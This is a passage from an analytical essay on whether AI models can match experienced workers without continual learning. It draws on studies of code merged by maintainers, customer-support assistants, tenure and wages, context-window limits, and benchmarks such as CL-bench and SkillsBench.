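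The gap in time horizons is also large. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Claude model in the study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success was measured by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. Both figures are rough because most tasks were of similar length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Failing to solve the problem is a plain error. Breaking other code is also an error, but sometimes only someone with local knowledge could have predicted it, as with the line that had to stay for backwards compatibility. Low quality includes bad style and disregard for the project's standards, so it covers failures both in general skill and in following local conventions.

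Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional changes that passed were of low quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. Developers therefore reduced both test failures and quality problems by training new models, without any of them learning on the job. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually receives comments and revises the work, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. Its study includes no model from 2026.

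Companies may be having similar trouble. CircleCI, which runs automated checks on software, analysed 28 million checks across thousands of teams. O'Reilly reports that overall activity rose 59%, while activity on the main version of the code fell 7% for the median team. These figures don't show how much of the extra code came from AI or why it didn't reach the main version, but they are consistent with code becoming easier to write but no easier to get accepted.

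### Reading the codebase instead of learning it

Amodei answers the argument from local knowledge by saying that a model can read what an employee would have to learn. In the February 2026 interview, he said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it is unfamiliar with their codebase or hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. He suspected that this was why AI had progressed so fast in coding, and doubted that many other jobs have anything similar. Amodei answered that, if so, reading the codebase gives the model everything a person would have to learn on the job. An employee might need six months to understand the code, he said, whereas the model "just did it in the context".

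The two men disagree less about programming than about the rest of the economy. Patel can accept that a model that reads the code doesn't need months on the job, and still deny that reading would replace that time in jobs where nobody writes down the local knowledge.

Even in programming, the code doesn't contain everything a developer needs to know. Here it contained the line that had to stay, but not the reason for keeping it. A lack of complaints about unfamiliarity doesn't prove much either, since users may describe the problem in other words, as did the developer who said that AI changed the wrong part of the code.

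A large project may also be too big for the context window. At roughly ten tokens per line, the average repository in METR's first trial would come to about 11 million tokens, whereas Amodei spoke of a window of a million. A model with that window must choose which files to read, and Kwa and colleagues found that the models of 2024 and early 2025 were often bad at this. Agents that were told a guide to an interface was available typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the guide only after an error. Better search would help with such failures, but it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded.

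Amodei can cite a figure from his own company, Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This is an answer to part of the objection from METR's merge studies, because none of those copies of Claude had spent a year at Anthropic, and the company had accepted their code into its own systems. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the figure counts only accepted code, so it doesn't show how many attempts engineers threw away, how often they corrected Claude, or how much they had to explain first.

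It also doesn't show how much of the engineers' judgement Claude has replaced. Amodei said in February that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. His example was someone who used to write kernels, small programs for AI chips, and now has Claude write them. In this example, a person with local knowledge still decides which kernel the company needs and asks for it, as the touring band's technician would if they wrote the request for a stage plot.

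Amodei said that models were already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he put the total speedup from coding models at only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If AI removes some of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, a 20% speedup corresponds to removing one sixth of the work, since 1 / (1 − 1/6) = 1.2. This calculation is crude because it ignores the time people spend checking the code and the more ambitious projects they may take on. Still, it fits Amodei's distinction between writing most of the code and doing most of an engineer's tasks. He expected the speedup to keep growing, so it may be higher by now.

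Programming also makes it hard to separate the strict claim about breadth from Amodei's weaker one, because the repository a model works on also gives it examples to learn from. A model that copies the style of neighbouring files is learning in context, so its success supports only the weaker claim.

A repository can also preserve what people and models learn while working on it. Once a maintainer has explained why an old line of code must stay, a person or an agent can add a comment or a test that every later copy of the model can find. With these notes, a model with fixed weights could do better in its second month on a project than in its first. This would be adaptation without continual learning, and it works well in programming because a program can't run until someone has written its instructions down. In video editing, by contrast, a client who asks for a shorter scene seldom records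 why.

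## Customer support: what months of experience are worth

METR's maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, but that range comes from four small jobs in one repository. Customer support allows a firmer estimate of what experience is worth, because thousands of people do much the same job and their employers count the problems each one solves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support workers while their company was introducing an AI assistant, so it could measure how much people improve over their first months and how much of that improvement a new worker can get from a model.

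### The company and its assistant

The company sells business software to small American firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A session lasts about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. The study's main measure is the number of problems a worker resolves per hour.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its output went only to the worker, who could send, edit or ignore each suggestion, so the study is about AI helping people rather than replacing them.

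Most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people trained the workers to use the assistant, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. As a result, some workers had the assistant well before colleagues who did the same job in the same office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate its effect:

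y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the output of worker i in month t. δ_t stands for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α_i stands for lasting differences between workers. AI_it is 1 if the worker has the assistant and 0 otherwise, X_it is how long the worker has been in the job, and ε_it is whatever remains. The effect of the assistant is β, which came to 0.30 problems per hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97.

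Managers decided which workers got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised trial. The company had earlier run a small randomised trial with about 50 workers, which gave similar results. However, the researchers had no records of its control group, so they had to compare the workers chosen to get the assistant with everyone else who lacked it.

### From 1.8 to 2.5 problems an hour

New workers resolved about 1.8 problems per hour. Those who never got the assistant reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a rise of 39%. Research on other workers found larger gains. *The role of peers in estimating tenure performance profiles* reports that call-centre workers' performance rose 64% in their first year, and *Tenure and output* (2008) found that output was 53% higher after eight months than at the start.

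Learning doesn't account for all of the 39%. Industry estimates put turnover in contact centres at 60% a year, so the people still there in the tenth month are not a random sample of those who started. In *Tenure and output*, workers who stayed longer produced more and learned faster early on. If the same is true in support, the average rises partly because weaker workers leave.

Workers who had the assistant from their first day solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months and more than 3 after five. Another group, who got it in their fifth month, improved at the ordinary pace until then and faster afterwards. These comparisons probably overstate the assistant's effect a little, because the workers who received it had already been somewhat more productive than those who never did.

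The benefit depended heavily on experience. People with less than a month in the job when the assistant arrived solved 0.7 more problems per hour. Those with more than a year's experience solved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's advice distracted the strongest workers or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

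### A model trained on the best workers

The assistant's developer had fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a large collection of support conversations. Labels on these conversations recorded, for example, whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These workers know when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer, but they would struggle to write down rules for either, as Polanyi's diagnosticians did with their own skill. The model learned some of the workers' skill from the recorded conversations.

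The text of the chats supports this account. After the assistant arrived, low-skilled workers changed their writing more than high-skilled workers did, and the two groups began to write more alike. The similarity between their messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For comparison, the same worker's messages from one month to the next scored only 0.67. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because customers also influence what a chat is about.

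The assistant's knowledge was static in the sense that it was ready before a worker's first day, and the assistant did not have to learn anything during the chat. But the knowledge was also local. It came from this company's customers and its best staff, so a general model would not have it at release. The result therefore supports the idea that a company can capture experience beforehand and give it to newcomers. It does not test Amodei's claim that breadth alone is enough, because the study has no group of workers who used an assistant built on GPT-3 without the extra training.

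The developer also updated the assistant as new chats came in, so its weights did change, though slowly. Workers who joined the rollout later started with a newer version, but they gained about as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier. Perhaps the first set of chats already contained most of what was worth learning. The company's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where these change quickly, an assistant trained on old chats might spread outdated practices.

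The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which does favour breadth, though only across one company's cases. It shortened those chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common and 11% for the rarest. Payroll, taxes and account access made up half of all chats, and even new workers soon know how to reset a password. Questions about deducting child support from an employee's wages come up much less often. The assistant's training data included enough moderately rare cases to make it useful, while any one worker had seen few of them. For the rarest topics it had little training data and sometimes offered nothing. A model trained on the whole company's cases can therefore make up for one person's limited experience, as long as somebody in the company has handled the problem before.

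People also kept some of what they learned from the assistant. During its occasional breakdowns, workers who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only a month showed little improvement. The lasting gains appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had mostly ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a model's fixed knowledge can help people adapt faster.

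### What staying in a job adds to pay

Few employers count output as carefully as a call centre does. For work in general, economists look at pay instead and ask how much of its growth comes from tenure, meaning time with one employer. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, give the usual starting point:

ln(w) = α + f(tenure) + g(experience) + u

where w is the wage, experience is the total time a person has worked, for any employer, and u is everything else that affects pay. Two problems make this hard to estimate. During a job, tenure and experience both grow by one year every year, so it is difficult to say which of them raised the wage. And people tend to stay in jobs that suit them and pay well. Long tenure would then go with high pay even if nobody learned anything by staying.

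Robert Topel's 1991 method deals with the first problem by subtraction. In an invented example, people who stay in a job get raises of 5% a year, and each additional year of earlier experience raises a new employee's starting pay by 3%. The remaining 2% a year is the return to tenure. Topel concluded that ten years with an employer add about 25% to pay.

Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, focused on the second problem. They used only the variation in tenure within each job, in effect comparing the same person's earlier and later years in the same job. The worker's ability and fit with the job can't distort that comparison as long as neither changes. They found that tenure had a small effect on wages, and concluded that most wage growth over a career comes from general experience and from moving to better jobs.

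Twenty years later, Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, reexamined the data and traced the disagreement to technical choices. Topel had paired wages with tenure from a different year, used a second survey to remove the general rise in wages, and used a different estimator. Altonji and Shakotko's preferred estimate of the wage gain from ten years of tenure was about 7% (0.066 on a logarithmic scale). Altonji and Williams estimated about 12% (0.11) and thought even this was probably too high.

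The disagreement continues. Theodoropoulos and Singleton reviewed 47 studies, whose estimates of how much up to ten years of tenure raises pay range from about zero to nearly 30%. They also applied several methods to the same British payroll records. With the simplest method, the estimated rise in pay over the first five years was about twice as steep as with an approach modelled on Altonji and Shakotko's. They conclude that such estimates are specific to the data and methods used, and that nobody should read them as a direct measure of firm-specific skills.

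The kind of experience employers pay for matters even more to Amodei's claim. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation are associated with wages 12% to 20% higher, and that once this is taken into account, time with a particular employer or in a particular industry matters relatively little. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* puts more weight on industry. Once it included a worker's total experience in the industry, Topel's 25% almost disappeared. The two papers differ on whether the skill belongs to the occupation or the industry, but both imply that workers keep most of it when they change employers. Knowledge shared by a whole trade is much more likely to appear in a model's training data than one company's habits.

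That would support Amodei's view if pay measured productivity, but early in a job pay probably understates the gain in productivity. One reason, from Becker's account of specific training, is that other firms will not bid for a skill that is useful only to the present employer, so that employer does not have to pay the skill's full value. *Tenure and output* compared output and pay and found that pay rose much more slowly than output over the first year and a half. At the support company, managers estimated that performance bonuses made up only 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, so a large rise in output could leave most of that pay unchanged.

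Later in a career, the error may go the other way. In *Tenure and output*, pay began to catch up after two years, although the evidence for this is less reliable. Some employers also reward seniority itself, or pay people less at first and more later to encourage them to stay. At these employers, a long-serving employee's higher wage is partly a reward for staying.

### The break-even rule with real figures

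The table applies the break-even rule to the estimates above, for a model that works without supplied context. The rows based on pay depend on the assumption that pay and productivity rise together.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Gain from experience (e) | Lead the model needs over a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altonji and Shakotko's preferred figure | Pay, ten years with one employer | 7% | 7% |
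| Altonji and Williams | Pay, ten years with one employer | 12% | 12% |
| Topel | Pay, ten years with one employer | 25% | 25% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Problems resolved per hour, eight to ten months | 39% | 39% |
| *Tenure and output* | Output, eight months | 53% | 53% |
| *The role of peers in estimating tenure performance profiles* | Call-centre performance, one year | 64% | 64% |

By Topel's figure, a model that never learns the job must be 25% better than a newcomer. If supplied files raised its output by 25%, it would only have to match the newcomer without them. At the support company, with the same gain from files, it would still have to be about 11% better than the newcomer without them, since 1.39 / 1.25 is about 1.11. These requirements are modest compared with those for the software tasks, and a model that can handle many chats at once might meet them through speed alone,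 provided it solved the customers' problems.

How hard it is to achieve such a lead depends on how much of e is local. If Kambourov and Manovskii are right, most of an experienced worker's advantage comes from skill in the occupation, which a model may already have from its training.

The table's standard matters even when an employer would otherwise hire a newcomer, because newcomers improve with experience. A model that resolves 2.0 problems per hour and retains nothing between chats would start 11% ahead of a new worker who resolves 1.8. If the worker improves steadily to 2.5 over nine months, they overtake the model's hourly rate during the third month, and after a little more than five months they have resolved more problems in total.

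More generally, if the worker will stay for T months, the model has to beat their average over the whole stay:

g_m / g_h > 1 + (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e(t) dt

where g_m is the model's output, g_h is the newcomer's output on the first day, and e(t) is the gain from experience after t months. With the same steady improvement, the model needs a lead of 13% if workers leave after six months, 24% if they stay a year and 32% if they stay two. People often learn fastest at the beginning, which would raise these figures.

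High turnover therefore makes the model more valuable. A contact centre that loses most of its staff every year keeps paying for new workers to learn the same things, and industry estimates put the cost of each departure at $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States. Newer workers who had the assistant were less likely to leave, so it may also have reduced turnover costs, but the company may have given it first to people it expected to stay.

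Forgetting is also less of a problem in support than in many jobs, because each chat usually brings a new customer, but it matters when something changes at the company. Managers at the support firm met each worker once a week, and might explain a new software bug or a change in tax rules. A worker who has heard about the bug recognises it the next time. A model would need a written note, as in a software repository. One note would reach every copy at once, which is faster than meeting with every worker.

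The employer also has a third option, which the comparison so far leaves out: giving the newcomer the assistant. After five months, workers with the assistant were resolving more than 3 problems per hour. A model working alone would have to be at least 67% more productive than an unassisted newcomer to keep up with them, even if the assistant were no better than the one from 2020.

### Learning from many users at once

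The support assistant learned from thousands of people and passed what it learned to each of them. Developers can do the same on a much larger scale. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says that the model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor, keeps learning after release from more than 400 million requests a day. This is continual learning in the strict sense, because using the product changes the model's weights.

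Patel does not think it answers his objection, because every request teaches the model the same thing, namely which edits programmers accept. Changing weights by small steps takes an enormous number of examples, and a product can collect enough only if all its users are, in effect, teaching it one skill. Patel says no one has yet shipped a model that learns different things for different users, because a single session may be enough to teach a person but provides too little data to improve a model's weights.

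A full-time support worker who goes from solving 1.8 problems per hour to 2.5 over nine months solves roughly 3,000 problems in that time. That is tiny compared with 400 million, though a 40-minute chat contains far more information than one proposed edit, and the worker already knew how to read, write and reason about software.

Pooling works best when what an assistant learns from one user is also true for the next. Asking about caps lock before resetting a password, for example, is useful almost anywhere. But if one company refunds customers for 60 days and another never gives refunds, a model trained on both companies' chats needs information about which company it is working for and what that company's policy is. The assistant in the study avoided this problem by pooling within a single firm. It had one set of products to learn and a great many conversations about them (the study's own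 data cover 3 million), so it had plenty of examples even though the knowledge was specific to that firm. There would be far fewer examples of one client's tastes or one project's history.

Patel argues that keeping everything in the context window, the obvious alternative, uses too much memory. He calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. By contrast, the model's weights hold less than a tenth of a bit for each token it read in training. This is far more compact, but the weights keep only a general impression of most of what the model read. Patel mentions ways to compress the context and doubts that memory is the main obstacle.

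Patel is more interested in moving lessons from the context into the weights. In one method, on-policy self-distillation, a model that has been through a long working session serves as the teacher. The developer trains the original model, which lacks the session's context, to make the same predictions. The aim is to keep what was useful in the session without memorising the transcript. If this worked with the data from one job, a support model could learn a company's products as a new employee does, and the distinction between pooled and individual learning would matter much less. He presents it as a promising idea for the coming years, not as a feature of current products.

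Pooled learning also needs a supply of good examples. At the support company, the best workers gradually followed more of the assistant's suggestions, even though their chats became slightly worse. Their chats were also training data for later versions of the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant during the study period, but they worry that top workers will come up with fewer new solutions for it to learn from. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the suggestions and write better ones, which would make teaching the model part of the job.

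### From helping workers to replacing them

A newer experiment makes the gains from assistance look less certain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a trial in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved workers' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the customers' problems. It also disrupted the work of the best performers, much as the older assistant had slightly lowered quality among top performers. A model can learn to write polite, fluent replies from almost any text, but solving a customer's problem may require knowledge of the order or the product, or the authority to act.

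Neither experiment shows how well AI would do on its own, and the effect of an assistant is a poor guide to how it would. Workers in the earlier study followed only 38% of the suggestions they received. Some of the rest were surely wrong, but others may have been good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than AI alone. A small gain from assistance could therefore come from a model that would do better by itself, or from one that succeeds only because a person catches its mistakes.

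A company that hands chats over to an AI could easily misread the results. If it sends password problems to the AI and payroll disputes to people, the AI will resolve a larger share of its chats and finish them faster even if it is worse at the job. The support company assigned chats to whoever was free. It could have sent a random share to AI alone, another to newcomers and another to workers with a year's experience, then counted how many customers in each group came back with the same problem.

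## The video editor: learning one client's preferences

Much of what a video editor learns about one client is useful nowhere else. By contrast, a support worker who learns to calm an angry customer can use the skill with the next one, and an assistant can pass it on to the whole company. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that his editors spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs he prefers. He then asked when he would be equally happy with a person who had edited his videos for six months or an AI that had done the same. Pooling data from thousands of users would not help much, because the editor has to learn Patel's particular preferences.

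### The saxophone pupil

Patel first set out the objection in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than 100 hours building tools from language models for the work that follows a recording, such as tidying automatic transcripts and choosing clips to post. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. By the February interview, he rated models about seven out of ten at choosing clips. He still hired people because they, unlike the models, improved with his feedback.

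Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A pupil tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never played, reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker piece. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the pupil after him. Patel thinks no notes could ever be good enough, but users have no other way to teach a model, because it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones.

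The comparison slightly understates what the models can do. A beginner lacks the skill, whereas a released model can already write and edit to some standard and mainly lacks knowledge of what this client wants. An experienced saxophonist who reads "play the second chorus more quietly" can do it on the first try. So notes should work better for preferences than for skills if somebody can put the preferences into words, but many clients can't and know only that, for example, a scene feels slow.

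Patel's experience shows that a model can pick up some of this within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraph and shows it the result. After about four paragraphs the suggestions improve, but the model loses what it has learned about his style when the session ends. His complaint is therefore mainly that the model doesn't keep what it learns.

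In the same essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, using the video editor as his example. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he added that either models will soon learn on the job, so training them on each skill beforehand is pointless, or they won't, and human-level AI is not imminent.

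Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning when he came on the podcast several months later, according to Transformer. In Sutskever's view, a highly capable mind would start out like a gifted school-leaver who learns quickly and could become a good doctor or programmer, but still has to learn the job. On this view, what a model knows at release is a poor measure of how valuable it will become.

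### Studying the client

Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model could learn the editor's job by using a computer as a person does. It could work out what to cut by watching Patel's earlier interviews, reading what people wrote about them on Twitter, looking through the history of edits, talking to his staff and asking him questions. He guessed there was a roughly even chance that this was one to three years away, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten.

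Amodei thought unreliable computer use was one of the main obstacles. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. Patel replied that better computer use would not be enough, because his text tasks required no computer use and he still couldn't teach a model to do them better.

The edit history and the audience's reactions are context given to the model, and asking Patel questions is a way of learning on the job. None of the sources on Amodei's list is therefore static knowledge. Broad knowledge may help a model interpret them, because training data with a lot of writing about film-making would include the usual reasons for cutting a scene. But for this job Amodei was in effect defending his weaker claim, that static knowledge and in-context learning together are enough.

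The edit history is probably the best of these sources, though it is hard to interpret. Suppose an editor removed ten seconds in which a guest scratched his head. The gesture may have been distracting, the answer dull, or the microphone rustling, and the model can't tell which from one cut. A few hundred cuts would make the reason easier to identify, especially if the model could also see the times a guest scratched his head and the editor left it in. For that, it needs the finished videos and the raw footage as well as a list of changes.

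Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputes the standard of human-like learning. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that AI systems will keep learning, but not in the way people do, just as they reason without reasoning like people. He compares the industry to engineers turning the Wright brothers' aircraft into a 737, no longer trying to build a bird. He found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was becoming much more useful, and expected stronger models to make such features seem almost magical.

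Lambert is right that the method doesn't matter to the client. If a model with a good file of notes edits as well as a person who has been on the job for six months, Patel has no reason to care that its weights never changed. But Lambert also argues that AI can be valuable without replacing human workers one for one. That doesn't support Amodei's larger claim, because a valuable AI could still be a worse editor than a person.

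In a reply that appears with a copy of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks Patel chose an easy case. He suspects that simple fine-tuning on Patel's examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet offered this as a convenient feature. He argues that people probably learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

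### Two years in a context window

The simplest substitute for a learning employee is a longer context window. The model starts each day with the complete record of every earlier day, so nobody has to decide what to keep. Assume that an editor's messages, transcripts and notes come to 30,000 tokens a day, about as much as the transcript of a two-and-a-half-hour interview. After 500 working days, or about two years, the record contains

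30,000 × 500 = 15,000,000 tokens

A window of one million tokens would be full after 33 days, and one of two million after 67.

Memory is the other constraint. While a model works, it stores some numbers for every token in its context so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Patel's figure of 320 KB per token for Llama 3 70B follows from that model's design. It has 80 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

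80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 320 KB

For two years of work, the total is

15,000,000 × 320 KB = 4.8 TB

For a single client, this would fill the memory of 60 AI chips with 80 GB each, leaving no room for the model itself. Six months, or about 125 working days, would take 1.2 TB.

Newer designs need less memory per token than Llama 3, so these figures are probably too high for current models. But they cover only text. In a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that an hour of video takes around a million tokens, so 30,000 tokens would hold less than two minutes of footage. An AI editor would have to work from the footage, discard it, and keep only a record of its decisions.

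*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) tests models that compress their context 16-fold, which would shrink the editor's record from 4.8 TB to 300 GB, but compression reduces accuracy. The best of three trial versions scored 71.6 on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Its score fell to 66.8 at 8,000 tokens and 63.6 at 16,000, which is only about half a day of the record. Ordinary models also do worse on longer texts, so compression may not explain the whole decline.

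Coding tools such as Claude Code compress more crudely, by replacing a long session with a written summary. Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that had taken them a lot of work, because the summary recorded the change but not the reason for it. An editor's summary could fail in the same way. A note to "keep the long pause at 41 minutes" is little use for the next video unless it also records that the guest had just been talking about his father's death.

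Developers can improve summaries by studying such failures. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) describes an existing method, ACON, which finds tasks that a model completes with the full record but fails with the summary. Another model compares the two attempts, infers what the summary lost, and rewrites the summarization instructions. A later round removes material that proved unnecessary. The method needs a way to tell success from failure, and it is harder to detect that a scene bores the client than that a program has crashed.

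### Why more context can make answers worse

Even with unlimited memory, a longer record can lower quality. For each new token, a model scores how relevant every earlier token is and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose one token holds the client's instruction and scores m points higher than n irrelevant tokens, which all have the same score. The instruction's share is then

exp(m) / (exp(m) + n)

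If m is 10, the share is 42% among 30,000 irrelevant tokens but only 0.15% among 15 million. Real models calculate many such sets of shares and can learn to score more sharply, so the example exaggerates the problem. It still shows why, as Amodei told Patel, a model trained on short texts may struggle with long ones. An editor's record also contains preferences the client has since abandoned, and an old instruction can look as relevant as the one that replaced it.

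*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from material that their training didn't cover. Experts wrote 500 contexts, each with up to 12 tasks, and spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material such as a country's legal system or a programming language, altered real documents, or used very recent or obscure sources. The inputs average 10,400 tokens, about a third of a day of the editor's record, and the context contains everything needed to solve the tasks. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of them.

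With the context, ten leading models of late 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Every model whose results the researchers broke down by length did worse on longer inputs, and Opus 4.5 declined most steeply.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of such tasks. So the best models may have learned most of what was in the material and missed a detail or two. GPT-5.1 also did the grading, but its grades matched those of two other models and of human checkers more than 90% of the time.

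In one task, a model had to use a drone's software manual to plan an urgent delivery of hazardous material. The user asked for a command to override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly noticed that the manual listed no such command, but its plan left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number and destination. Across all models, more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the context, at least 60% misused something in it, and many did both.

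Models did worst when they had to infer a rule from data, as an editor does when working out a client's taste from old edits. They averaged 11.8% on these tasks, roughly six percentage points below the tasks in which the context stated the rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 17,502 specification items in CL-bench back to the task or its context and found that 71.6% were explicitly stated. Only 2% came from implicit examples and 0.8% from conventions or repeated structure. A much larger share of a client's preferences would probably come from these sources. The same paper tested twelve methods for helping models with the benchmark, and they improved little on giving the model the full context.

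Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test that is closer to the editor's situation. Its 405 tasks use everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's behaviour, so a model has to learn from scattered remarks instead of a well-organised manual. Several generations of models have appeared since the original CL-bench study, so its scores are out of date. When interpreting newer scores, it still matters whether a task requires following a stated rule or inferring an unstated one.

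### Notes for the next job

Carried notes avoid the memory problem by keeping only what seems useful. At the end of a job, the model writes down what it learned and saves the note outside the context window. When the next job starts, it searches its notes and loads the relevant ones. This can fail if a note is wrong, or if the model doesn't find it or applies it badly.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written procedures help AI agents. Its "skills" are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples, that explain how to do a type of task without containing the answer to any particular one. The researchers ran 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks that programs can check, with and without the skills, three times each. Skills from human experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination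 improved.

With skills, success rose from 23.3% to 47.4% in media production, but only from 37.6% to 49.2% in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where training data cover the procedures poorly. If so, models lack much professional know-how that a specialist can fit into a few files, which counts against the idea that training has already given them depth in every field. But the study included only five media tasks. The researchers also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

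Models did much worse with instructions they had written themselves. In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before attempting the task, and its success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Human-written skills had raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some put so much effort into writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark.

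This is weaker evidence against an AI editor's notes than it seems. The agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to record. An AI editor would write its notes after the client had seen the video and complained.

Finding the right note can also be difficult. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers first told agents to load the right skills, then let them decide, and later made them search a collection of about 34,000. Performance dropped substantially even while the right skills were available. One client's notes would be far fewer but more alike.

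Good advice can also do harm in the wrong place. In the earlier edition of SkillsBench, human-written skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 percentage points. *SoK* reports that the worst drop came on a task the model already did well, where the skills gave it conflicting guidance. A competent editor who reads "cut all pauses" would still leave the one after the guest mentions his father. A model might cut that pause because of the note, even if it would have left it in otherwise.

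### From the session into the weights

Changing the weights could in principle avoid both the growing record and the search through notes. In self-distillation, the route Patel described, the student attempts a task without the record of the session, and at each token training moves its predictions closer to those of the teacher, a copy of the model that has the record in its context. In simplified form, training reduces

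L = Σₜ D( p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎), p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the task, y₍<t₎ is what the student has written so far, and c is the record of the session. p gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token, p_θ gives the student's, and D measures how far apart they are.

A model with Patel's comments in its context might give a 5% probability to zooming in on a guest's face, while the student, the same model without the comments, gives 40%. Training lowers the student's probability towards 5%, so it behaves more as if it had read the comments.

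The method has two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning for a job like this. It doesn't need an automatic score for video quality, and it corrects the student at every token instead of giving one result at the end. However, once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt builds on that mistake and departs from what the teacher would have written. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. The larger limitation is that the student can learn only what the teacher has inferred from the session. If the teacher infers the wrong reason for Patel cutting a scene, training makes that error permanent.

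Patel also describes a more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming. After a session, the model would build simulations of the client's work and practise on them, as some game-playing systems practise many imagined moves for each real one. EfficientZero, for example, would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played it for two hours. But an Atari game displays a score, while a simulated Patel would have to react to a video as the real one would, and the model is still trying to learn how he reacts.

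Any change to a network's weights risks catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. A change that improves the network's handling of Patel's jump cuts may damage its French. Transformer contrasts this overlap with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

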